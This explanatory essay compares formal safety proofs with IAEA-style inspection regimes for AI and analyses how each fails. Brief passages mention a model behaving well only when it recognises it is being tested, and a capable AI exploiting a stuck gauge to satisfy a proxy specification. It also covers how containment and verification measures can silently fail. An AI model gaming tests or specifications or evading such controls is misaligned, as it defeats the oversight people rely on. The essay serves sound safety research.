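# How Safety Proofs and Inspections Fail: Brittle and Graceful Failure in AI Safety Regimes

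## Proof and inspection as two ways to assure AI safety

AI safety assurance means giving people good reason to believe that an AI system will not cause a specified harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computers. At present it rests mostly on testing, in which developers and outside evaluators try to provoke bad behaviour before release and the developer fixes what they find. Researchers and governments have also proposed two approaches that demand more. Under a proof-based regime, an AI system may run only with a checked mathematical argument that it meets a stated safety requirement. Under an inspection-based regime, developers declare what they are doing, inspectors compare the declarations with what they can see and measure, and a violation brings a response. The first approach comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves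 programs correct, and the second comes from arms control, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) checks on nuclear material.

### What a safety proof is

The case for proof starts from the fact that testers can miss things. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Worse, a model might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

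They want the assurance to rest instead on three parts. The world model is the formal description of the AI system's surroundings. The safety specification is the formal statement of what the system must not do. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model and produces a certificate that others can audit.

Take a program that controls an insulin pump. Its world model would describe how the pump delivers a dose, how accurate the glucose sensor is and how the patient's blood sugar responds. The specification might be that the total dose in any 24 hours never exceeds a limit set by the doctor. If S is the program, W the world model and φ the specification, the theorem has this form:

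*For every input, and for every course of events that W allows while S is running, φ holds.*

Testing cannot show that a property holds for every input. A tester can try a million glucose readings, but the theorem covers all possible sequences of readings, including those nobody thought of. However, the theorem concerns S inside W, so it applies to the pump on a patient's belt only if W accurately describes that pump and that patient.

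Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees. The verifier may establish only that the probability of breaking the specification, according to W, is below some bound, or it may produce an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power increases. Both guarantees require W to cover all the system's future effects that bear on the specification. Where feasible, W should also err on the side of allowing too many outcomes, because a proof that holds for all of them also holds for the ones that are actually possible.

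An engineer can attempt this for an insulin pump. It is harder to do for a general-purpose AI that writes code and corresponds with strangers, because the AI's effects depend on other people's decisions, and nobody has a complete formal description of those. The specification is also hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues would like to rule out actions that cause harm to humans, but they concede that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define formally.

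### Where the proof proposal comes from, and how far it has got

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) present the boldest version of this proposal in *Provably safe systems*, where they call proof the only path to guaranteed control of AI at or above the human level. They argue that although finding a proof can be very hard, a proof checker (the program that accepts or rejects a written proof) can verify it mechanically on cheap and reliable hardware. People therefore need not trust the AI that wrote the proof. No AI can prove a falsehood, however clever or hostile it is, and the checker needs no information about the AI's motives.

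Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in his 1998 thesis, is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to physical equipment. AI chips would run only programs that had a valid proof, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without one. In their example, terrorists who want to design and release a virus face a check at every stage, from the design software to the drones that would spread it. Regulation would resemble drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce it automatically.

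They propose that neural networks discover useful algorithms, which AI tools would then turn into code with a proof attached. They do not propose to prove theorems about today's large neural networks, whose inner workings they regard as too messy. In 2023 they considered writing such code and proving it correct to be the two really hard steps. People had done both for seL4, a small operating-system core, but only with enormous effort. The plan depends on AI doing the same kind of work quickly and at scale.

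A year later, Dalrymple and colleagues expanded this manifesto into a research programme that allowed for probabilities as well as strict proofs. The 17 authors included Tegmark and Omohundro themselves and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

As of 2025, no methods existed for proving that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time) behaves safely. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, describes formal verification as a complete guarantee given its assumptions, but adds that current methods could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Tegmark helped to write the document and Dalrymple contributed to it, and neither is a sceptic of formal verification. It lists narrower uses for formal verification: code that AI writes,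 the software around a model, and the measures that contain the model.

That judgement is more than a year old, and the field moves fast. Still, the international proposals of autumn 2026 call for developers to test and contain their systems and to accept outside evaluation. Press accounts of the proposals mention no demand for proof, as one would expect if no developer could supply one.

### How an inspection regime works

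The IAEA, the United Nations' "nuclear watchdog", is the working example of inspection. It supports civilian nuclear technology, develops safety and security standards, and, through its Department of Safeguards, checks that states do not divert nuclear material or equipment to weapons. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 of the department's tools and sorts them by three streams of information: what the state reports, what the agency collects itself, and everything else, from news reports and scientific papers to information from other governments.

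A state under a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency first declares the nuclear material at each facility item by item, giving its type, quantity, form and location and any change since the last report. How much access inspectors then get depends on which agreements the state has signed. On site they take their own measurements, and analysts work out whether the material present matches what the reports imply. Roughly once a year the agency concludes whether the state has kept its obligations. Governments ultimately decide how to respond to a violation. The agency's Board of Governors can report a state to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot force a state to comply by itself.

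Krawec credits the system's success to comparison across the streams. A government that falsifies its reports must also make the false figures agree with the inspectors' measurements, trade data and journals. The department's database of open sources takes in new material twice a day. It is valuable largely because it helps catch undeclared activity, at sites or with material the state has not reported. An inventory count at a declared plant will not reveal a plant the state left off its list.

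Each round of this cycle leaves some uncertainty. Inspectors work with a detection probability, the chance that they find a violation of a given size within a given time, and hope it is high enough to deter violators.

### The calls for an "IAEA for AI"

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how the cycle might apply to AI. Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run, the often months-long computation that produces a model. Auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres and could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Inspectors could then visit to compare the chips with the reports. A government could halt an offending run and stop the company from amassing advanced chips, and an International AI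 Agency would monitor the national systems.

Belfield draws on nuclear oversight because frontier AI training has similar physical features. It needs scarce chips and huge, visible buildings, so he argues that international oversight could concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. He finds the chip supply chain even more concentrated than the one for nuclear goods, with only one to three companies at many steps.

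Scientists, companies and governments have made similar calls. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a series of dialogues among AI scientists, suggests an international body that could eventually use verification methods, with market access as the reward for compliance. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an organisation through which the world could slow frontier development if necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*. On 21 September more than 20 political leaders, led by Finland and Norway, jointly called for control of frontier models and urged UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). In October about 400 scientists asked for a body to oversee containment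 standards and incident reporting, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

As of late 2026, no worldwide body has the right to inspect AI developers. The leaders' call is not binding and creates no agency, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The list of signatories in Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) does not include the United States, China or the UK. Krawec rates an AI version of the IAEA's inventory report as a poor short-term prospect because it needs a central authority with the power to demand such reports. California law and the EU's AI Act do impose binding duties. Who may enforce rules internationally is still unsettled, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

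So far, the United States and China have only a dialogue on AI. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* describes plans to exchange methods for testing models before release and to notify each other of serious incidents, but does not mention inspections. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that President Trump has declared US opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

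Specialists disagree about how much more is possible. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that outsiders can verify and audit some constraints on frontier development. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an article for *Foreign Affairs*, sees little hope for now of a binding US–China treaty on the pace of development and proposes a standards body instead. According to a Bulgarian summary of the article, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, this body would certify countries whose laws met its standards, much as the Financial Action Task Force assesses governments' rules against money laundering, but would not place international inspectors inside companies. Countries may agree to this more easily, but it would be a much weaker arrangement than an AI equivalent of the IAEA.

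### Decentralised development and the argument for inspection

In decentralised AI development, many separate parties develop AI, and no authority has access to all of them. The parties may be companies in rival countries, groups that train a model across scattered computers, or individuals who modify a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

Decentralisation makes inspection harder. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy calls an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control. Belfield concedes that his scheme would be much less appealing if distributed training advanced or better algorithms reduced the need for giant data centres.

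Freely published models are also awkward for proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a malicious user could not run such a model in a forbidden way on hardware that requires a proof. But every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to build in the check, so their approach depends on control of the same chip supply as Belfield's inspections do.

If neither regime can count on reaching everyone under ideal conditions, it matters a great deal how each one fails. Doubts about proof on this score are not new. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whom *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes, remarked that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. The mathematics would still be valid, but it would no longer describe the actual world. An inspectorate that loses access to one building, by contrast, still has the other buildings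 and its outside sources, and it knows which door has closed. A common argument for preferring inspection generalises from this contrast. It has three premises, none of them obvious:

1. A safety proof with a false assumption fails silently and completely.
2. Inspection weakens by measurable degrees.
3. Decentralised AI development makes a gradual, measurable loss of protection preferable to a silent and complete one.

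Conclusion: inspection suits decentralised AI development better than proof does.

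## What brittle, graceful and silent failure mean

The premise that a flawed safety proof fails "silently and completely" makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The word "brittle" often stands for both, and for other things besides. Four questions need separate answers:

1. How much protection does one defect remove? The failure is brittle if a small defect removes most or all of it, and graceful if protection declines roughly in proportion to the defect.
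2. Does the loss give a signal? The failure is silent if nothing in the regime's normal output shows it.
3. Who else loses protection at the same moment? A shared failure is one defect that removes protection from many systems or developers at once.
4. Can anyone repair the loss before harm follows?

The insulin pump can also illustrate graceful failure. Suppose the doctor's limit is 50 units a day. The program enforces it by stopping after 1,000 strokes of the pump, because in the world model each stroke delivers 0.05 units. In one faulty batch of pumps, a stroke actually delivers 0.06 units. The assumption is false, so the theorem no longer applies to those pumps. But the program still stops after 1,000 strokes, so the patient gets at most 60 units, a fifth over the limit.

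Suppose instead that a worn valve lets insulin flow through by gravity, whether or not the pump is running. Counting strokes then no longer limits the dose, so the failure is brittle. Both failures are silent because the display never shows more than 50 units. The faulty batch affects thousands of patients, while the worn valve affects one. The time available for repair depends on things the proof doesn't cover, such as how often the patient tests their blood.

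Whenever an assumption is false, the theorem no longer guarantees safety, but how much protection is lost depends on which assumption is false and how far it is from true. The common argument for inspection treats losing the guarantee as the same as losing the protection.

Avižienis et al., in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, classify failures separately by whether a warning accompanies them, whether all users see the same fault, and how bad the consequences are. Their term "silent failure" is easy to misread, because it means that a computer stops sending anything at all. This can be fairly safe, since other machines may notice the missing messages. When the output looks normal but the protection has gone, they call the failure "unsignaled".

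### Two accounts of brittleness

Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines brittleness as a rapid fall-off or collapse in performance when events push a system past the limits of what it can handle. These limits can be sharp or blurred, and they move. In his experience, the people responsible for a system are usually overconfident about where its limits are. He calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch beyond those limits when something unexpected happens.

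Graceful extensibility is more demanding than graceful failure. A hospital that loses a tenth of its nurses and treats a tenth fewer patients has failed gracefully. It shows graceful extensibility if it responds to a mass-casualty event by calling in off-duty staff and reopening closed wards.

Inspectors can adapt to surprises by following up a tip or devising a new measurement, whereas a finished proof stays as it is until someone revises it. But Woods describes three ways in which this capacity breaks down, and an inspectorate could suffer from any of them. Its responses may become too slow to keep up with events, its departments may work at cross-purposes, or it may cling to an outdated approach and explain away contrary evidence, which is how Woods reads the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. He would judge how close an organisation is to collapse by how much of its capacity to respond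 it has already used up. Inspectors with no time to spare may produce the same routine reports as inspectors with plenty, until something unexpected happens.

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle offer an explanation of where brittleness comes from, whereas Woods is mostly concerned with how organisations cope at their limits. They model a forest as a 32 by 32 grid of cells, each either empty or holding a tree. A spark lands on one cell. If that cell holds a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The yield is the share of cells planted minus the share that burns on average.

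If the forester plants at random, the yield rises with the number of trees until clusters of trees join up across the forest. After that, a single spark can burn most of the forest, and the yield falls. A forester who knows where sparks tend to land can get a much higher yield, above 0.9 in the model, by planting densely and leaving lines of empty cells as firebreaks, mostly where sparks are likely.

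The designed forest has weaknesses that the random one lacks. One tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through to the next block. If sparks start to land evenly across the forest, they hit the large blocks that the forester left unbroken because fires there seemed unlikely. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) describes such systems as "robust yet fragile" and presents the combination as inevitable rather than an accident of engineering. Carlson and Doyle emphasise that their forest is not a realistic model of any particular system. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides firmer support for one class of systems, showing that networks with linear dynamics cannot have both the best possible performance and the best possible robustness.

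A safety proof is much like the designed forest, in that it is strong against everything in the world model and may be weak against anything outside it. How close the resemblance is depends on how tightly the designers optimised. Carlson and Doyle note that a forester can accept a lower yield in exchange for tolerance of flaws or of a second spark. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a world model that allows for more outcomes than can really occur, which is a similar trade. Inspection can also be over-optimised. If an inspectorate sends everyone to the sites where it expects violations, it leaves the other sites unchecked, like the forester's blocks without firebreaks.

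*Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) divided the same forest among many owners, each looking after their own plot. The forest remained surprisingly robust, partly because owners' firebreaks also protected their neighbours' plots. It also became more uniform, and so less sensitive to a change in where lightning struck. This suggests that some of the brittleness comes from a single designer relying on a single forecast.

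*Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) defines a property of a system as robust if it does not change under a given set of perturbations. Anyone who calls a regime brittle should be able to name the property, the system and the perturbation. The pump's dose limit is fairly robust to a small error in the stroke volume but fragile to a leaking valve. A backup may also protect against only some faults. When the Ariane 5 rocket's main flight computer crashed on the first launch, its backup had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The second computer made the rocket robust to a random hardware fault, but not to a bug that both computers shared.

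### How much risk a possible flaw adds

A proof may give a very low probability of catastrophe, but that figure assumes that the proof is sound and applies to the real system. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it does not. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the safety argument is sound. Then:

*P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)*

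P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and is the only one of these numbers that a safety report normally gives. Suppose a proof puts it at 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a flaw in the argument, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if there is one:

*P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 10⁻⁴*

The risk is about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the proven figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Improving the proof from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would make no noticeable difference. Nor would a strict proof that the catastrophe is impossible, since this only sets P(X|A) to zero. Halving the chance of a flaw would halve the risk.

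Estimated retraction rates offer a rough check on the 1% figure for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and they treat this as a lower bound on serious errors. However, biomedical papers are a poor guide to computer-checked proofs. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. A proof checker should catch nearly all mistakes of calculation, but it cannot check whether the theory or the model fits the world. For example, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

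A flaw can also go unnoticed for years without doing any harm. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists estimated the risk that its collisions would create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They put it below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, arguing that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars or planets. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark, later a co-author of *Provably safe systems*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom spotted a gap in this argument. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected argument put the risk even lower, under 10⁻¹² per year. The original argument had failed silently, but either the repair came in time or, by luck, the flaw did not matter.

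A proof's brittleness affects P(X|not A). Suppose the AI system would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with no safety proof at all. The calculation above then describes a completely brittle proof, because a flaw returns the risk to 1%. If the proof failed more gracefully, so that a flawed proof still removed nine-tenths of the risk, P(X|not A) would be 0.1% and the total would fall to one in 100,000. Cutting P(X|not A) tenfold therefore reduces the total as much as cutting the chance of a flaw tenfold, but Ord and colleagues find P(X|not A) the hardest number to estimate.

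Ord and colleagues argue that when an argument puts a risk at a tiny value, doubt about the argument is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other value is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at a conference on catastrophic risks, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of not having made a mistake.

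This correction changes the figures for inspection much less, because inspectors do not claim such tiny numbers. If they admit to missing one violation in ten, a small chance of an error in their calculation hardly changes the figure. That makes the figure more believable, but it does not make anyone safer. In the example, the possibly flawed proof reduces the risk from 1% to 0.01%. Inspectors who caught and stopped nine out of ten violations would reduce it only to 0.1%, even if every catastrophe had to begin with a violation.

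### Cases that do not fit the usual pairing

Inspection can fail silently, although people who prefer it usually associate it with visible, graceful failure and proof with silent, brittle failure. A household smoke alarm, a simple inspection device, samples the air and stays quiet both when it finds no smoke and when its battery is dead. Many alarms chirp when the battery runs low, but people ignore the chirp or take the battery out. Fire data in Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms* attribute 25% of alarm failures to dead batteries and 43% to batteries that someone had removed or disconnected. Campus Safety's *Cut Your Risk of Dying in a Home Fire* (2024) reports an American survey that tested alarms in people's homes and found that 16% of households believed all their alarms worked but had at least one with a fault.

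Similarly, an inspectorate's report of no violations looks the same whether there were none or the inspectors were unable to see them.

A dead battery leaves a household with no protection from its smoke alarm, but across a whole country dead batteries cause a gradual loss of protection that statisticians can measure. NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* found that alarms wired to the mains went off in 94% of the fires large enough to trigger them, compared with 81% for battery-powered alarms. The same defect is brittle and silent for the household but graceful and visible for the fire service, which is why Alderson and Doyle insist on naming the system.

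A proof can fail with a warning if a sensor monitors its assumptions. The warning is useful because the theorem has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantee holds." In ordinary logic, such a statement is true whenever the assumptions are false, whether or not the guarantee holds. In reactive synthesis, software automatically builds a controller from a formal specification. *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (2022) points out that the controller may behave arbitrarily once an assumption fails. According to *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), some controllers stop responding in any useful way.

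For the insulin pump, the remedy might be a flow sensor that compares the amount of insulin passing through the tube with the number of strokes. If the two don't match, this runtime monitor closes a second valve and sounds an alarm. The original proof has still failed, but the patient knows and the insulin has stopped. The monitor needs its own source of information, though. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that defences can fail when they share assumptions or information with the system they protect, and a monitor that estimated the flow by counting strokes would miss both the faulty batch and the leaking valve. Some assumptions can't be monitored at all. If a proof assumes that a message will eventually arrive, no sensor can show that this is false, since the message may still be on its way.

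Designers can also make the guarantee a matter of degree. *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* replaces true and false with a finer scale and requires that a minor breach of the assumptions cause at most a minor breach of the guarantee. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (2012) requires only that the system fail finitely many times if the environment breaks the assumptions finitely many times. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) revise the specification after an observed violation, weakening the guarantee as little as possible. In their case studies, they found revisions that did not weaken it at all.

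These methods apply to controllers that have precise specifications and are far simpler than a general-purpose AI, and they start from assumptions that somebody has written down. Still, they show that a proof with a false assumption need not fail silently and completely.

A bridge with a load margin is hard to classify as simply brittle or graceful. Suppose engineers rate it for lorries of 40 tonnes but build it to hold 60. A 45-tonne lorry breaks the rule without consequence, but a 65-tonne lorry brings the bridge down. Protection stays complete up to 60 tonnes and then vanishes, rather than declining in proportion to the overload. Proofs can have such margins too. With *DCSYNTH* (2017), a tool for reactive synthesis, a designer can require the guarantee to hold as long as the assumptions have failed no more than a chosen number of times.

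A margin can shrink silently. If rust lowers the bridge's true strength from 60 tonnes to 46, ordinary traffic still crosses as before. A margin also protects only against a greater amount of the hazard it was designed for. Extra strength against lorries doesn't help if a flood washes away the foundations. Ord and colleagues similarly warn that cautious estimates are not enough when the model or theory may be wrong.

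### Graceful detection and graceful harm

The case for inspection rests on the idea that it weakens gradually. This is true of detection, but harm may still grow suddenly as detection declines.

If inspectors lose access to one site and their probability of detecting a violation falls from 90% to 80%, their chance of missing one doubles, from 10% to 20%. When each violation does a little damage, such as a company slightly exceeding a limit on computing power, twice as many missed violations will do roughly twice the damage, so detection and harm both degrade gracefully. But if a single violation is the release of a model that helps someone start a pandemic, the harm may go from nothing to catastrophe in one step, even though the probability of disaster rises gradually as detection weakens.

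Even the probability may jump, because inspection works partly by deterrence. Imagine a developer who stands to gain G from an undetected violation and to lose L if inspectors catch it. If d is the detection probability, cheating pays on average when:

*(1 − d) × G > d × L*

If the gain is five times the loss, cheating is worthwhile whenever d is below about 83%. The developer therefore complies when d is 90% but cheats when it is 80%, so a fall of ten percentage points raises the chance of an undetected violation from zero to 20%. Real developers do not calculate so neatly, and their different thresholds would smooth out the jump across a large group. But a government or company that expects a decisive advantage from powerful AI might well value the gain at many times the penalty.

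Detection must also come early enough to be useful. If a thief can copy a model's weights in an afternoon, a 90% chance of discovering the theft within a month may protect nobody. Nuclear inspectors include a time limit in their goals for this reason, and AI inspectors would probably need one too.

Proof and inspection fail in similar ways when judged by the same measure. A particular proof is either sound or flawed, and inspectors either catch a particular violation or miss it. If the share of flawed proofs rises from 1% to 2%, the risk they add doubles, just as it does when inspectors miss 20% of violations instead of 10%. The usual argument compares one broken proof with the average performance of an inspectorate. Both regimes weaken gradually when averaged over many cases, but either can fail completely in a single case with catastrophic stakes.

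## What a safety proof assumes

Whether a safety proof protects anyone depends on its assumptions. For example, a water tank must never hold more than 1,000 litres. Once a minute, a controller reads the gauge and sets the inlet valve open or closed until the next reading. It opens the valve only if the gauge shows 940 litres or less. The engineers believe that at most 50 litres a minute can flow in.

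### The architecture, step by step

In their formal definition of a guaranteed safe AI system, Dalrymple and colleagues add a fourth part, the policy, to the world model, safety specification and verifier. For the tank, the four are:

1. The policy, a rule that chooses an action on the basis of past observations and actions. Here the rule is to open the valve at 940 litres or less and close it otherwise.
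2. The world model, which takes a state of the world and an action and gives the set of things that could happen next, with probabilities where the engineers know them. If the valve is open, the level rises by at most 50 litres before the next reading. If the valve is closed, the level does not rise.
3. The safety specification, which gives each pairing of a policy with a world model a score from 0 to 1. Here the score is 1 if the level can never exceed 1,000 litres, and 0 otherwise.
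4. The verifier, which computes or estimates the score. The controller may run only if the score is 1.

The proof assumes that the tank starts with at most 990 litres. If a reading is 940 or less, the valve may open, and the level can reach at most 990 before the next reading. If the reading is above 940, the valve is closed and the level cannot rise. Either way, the tank holds at most 990 litres a minute later, so the same argument applies to every minute after that. The level therefore stays at least 10 litres below the limit.

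The same proof works if an AI decides when to fill the tank, perhaps to buy water when it is cheap. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach by Dalrymple's co-author Nora Ammann, Steve Omohundro describes a "gatekeeper" that stands between a complicated AI and its actions in the world. The tank's gatekeeper would let the AI open the valve only when the tank held 940 litres or less. The engineers would prove a theorem about this simple gatekeeper and not need to understand the AI.

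Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, from level 0, which gives no quantitative assurance, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough tests. At levels 6 and 7, the verifier would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever. At level 8, it also measures how much it has not yet covered. At level 9, it gives a sound bound, a figure that the true probability of failure in the world model does not exceed. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee.

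The tank proof above is at level 10. For a level 9 guarantee, suppose the world model gives a probability of at most 10⁻¹³ per minute that the valve jams open. Over 10,000 minutes, or about a week, the verifier can prove that the probability of an overflow is at most 10,000 × 10⁻¹³ = 10⁻⁹. If the pipework is too complicated for this calculation, the engineers can simulate many weeks and count the overflows. Their estimate improves with more computing power, but Ammann acknowledges that nobody can fully trust it at any given moment, because some rare kind of failure may not yet have occurred in the simulation.

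World models are also ranked. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model with a formal proof that it is faithful to the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. This severely limits what the engineers can prove, since a proof that assumes less about the world also establishes less about it. They can show that the controller never sends the "open" signal when the reading is above 940, but that remains true even when the gauge is broken and water is pouring over the side.

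### Four places where a false assumption can enter

The world model may be wrong about the inflow, for example because a storm pushes it above 50 litres a minute. It may also omit a way for water to enter while the valve is closed, such as a gardener putting a hose through the hatch. An omission is harder to find than a wrong number because the model has no line for a reviewer to question. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which applies the approach to AI agents that use software tools, requires the model to cover every relevant change while the agent is working, including changes that other people make. A proof that an agent's own payments cannot overdraw an account is little use if someone else can withdraw money from it. One remedy is to restrict who else has access.

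The specification may be wrong even if the world model is perfect. A controller that never opens the valve meets the tank's specification, but the town gets no water. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that a certificate proves only that an action meets the encoded condition, and leaves it to governance to ensure that the condition reflects safety. The problem gets worse when the specification uses a stand-in for what people care about. Suppose the engineers require that the gauge reading, rather than the water level, never exceed 1,000. A simple controller would not exploit the difference, but a capable AI with the goal of storing as much water as possible might discover that it can keep filling the tank when the gauge sticks. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such stand-ins can track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system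 optimises for them.

The proof checker may accept an invalid proof, such as one for a controller that opens the valve at 990 litres. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) gives four conditions for an accepted proof to guarantee that the deployed system is safe, and one is that the checker accepts only valid proofs. This condition has the same logical form as the safety claim because it covers every possible input. A single wrongly accepted proof refutes it, but no number of correct decisions can establish it. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker, so experts can review it line by line. However, a bug in a widely used checker could affect every system that relies on it.

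Finally, the machine that runs may differ from the one in the theorem. An installer might load an old version of the program with a threshold of 994 instead of 940, or a compiler might mistranslate correct code. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one of the two critiques that Ammann mainly answers, gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make the lander fail, but it did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself.

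*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies PocketFlow, a small framework that carries out an AI model's requests to read files or use tools. The proof assumes nothing about the AI model. It covers every action the model could request through the framework, so it holds however capable or hostile the model is. But it still relies on the safety policy, the match between the framework's abstract model and its actual program, the verification software and its compiler, and a small piece of code that passes the AI's requests in. It also assumes that the AI has no other way to affect the outside world, so it would not cover an agent that could run commands directly on the computer.

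### Proofs that hold vacuously

A safety theorem can be true for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a contradiction in the world model. Suppose one engineer writes into the model that at most 50 litres a minute flow into the tank, and another, working from the data sheet for a bigger pump, adds that at least 60 litres a minute always do. The theorem covers every course of events that the model allows, and the model now allows none. The theorem is therefore true of any controller, even one that never closes the valve, and the proof checker is correct to accept the proof.

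A proof can also hold vacuously when its assumptions don't contradict each other. For example, a proof might show that the controller sounds an alarm after every overflow in its log. If the controller never writes to the log, the proof holds because the log is empty.

Moon and Varshney found a failure of this kind in their own work. They had language models write the specifications and proofs for two AI workflows, using a template that listed the kinds of information a safety condition could refer to. The template did not fit the second workflow, which looked up documents to answer questions. A language model with access to the workflow's code detected the mismatch and left the relevant field blank. The safety condition applied to every entry in that field. Because there were no entries, the condition was automatically true, and the behaviour it should have governed went unchecked.

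Moon and Varshney had used three safeguards to catch bad specifications. The first checked that the specification was well formed. The second removed the proof's substance and required the result to fail. The third inserted a plausible mistake and required that to fail too. A condition with no real content passed all three, and the verification software accepted the final proof. This is a clear example of a silent failure, although it occurred in an experiment and they reported it themselves. When they hid the code from the language model, it used the template's field as a stand-in for the right one, and the resulting condition had real content.

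They also recommend showing that each safety condition applies to something that can actually happen. For the tank, the engineers would have to produce at least one week, possible in the world model, in which water flows in. This test takes little effort and would expose the contradictory pump data. It would also expose the empty log if the engineers insisted on seeing an overflow in the log, but it would not reveal the hose.

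### How much protection a false assumption removes

As with the insulin pump, the tank may still be safe when a false assumption voids the guarantee. If the true maximum inflow is 60 litres a minute rather than 50, the level can rise from 940 to exactly 1,000, and the controller still meets the specification. At 70 litres a minute, the tank can go over the limit by 10 litres before the valve closes. An inflow up to 20% above the assumed maximum therefore does no harm, and beyond that the possible overflow grows linearly with the error. The hose is more like the pump's worn valve, because even 5 litres a minute will eventually flood the building if nobody is using any water.

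Probabilistic guarantees can also weaken gradually, and there is a general formula for this. It uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two probability distributions assign to the same event. Suppose the world model's probabilities for what happens next differ from the true ones by at most ε in total variation, at every step and for every current state and action.

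Now imagine running the model and the real world side by side from the same starting point. It is possible to match them up so that at each step they do the same thing with probability at least 1 − ε. The chance that they are still together after T steps is then at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. As long as they have stayed together, either both have come to harm or neither has. The probability of harm in the real world can therefore differ from the probability in the model by no more than:

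*1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ Tε*

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a version of this by tracking how much the two distributions overlap. (They measure error as twice the total variation, so their formula has ε/2 where this one has ε.) The simpler bound, Tε, is nearly exact when it is small but useless when it is large, since it soon exceeds 1. Researchers who build safety filters for learning systems use the same reasoning in reverse. *RECREG* (2026), for example, allows a model error of ε/H per step to keep the total error over H steps below ε.

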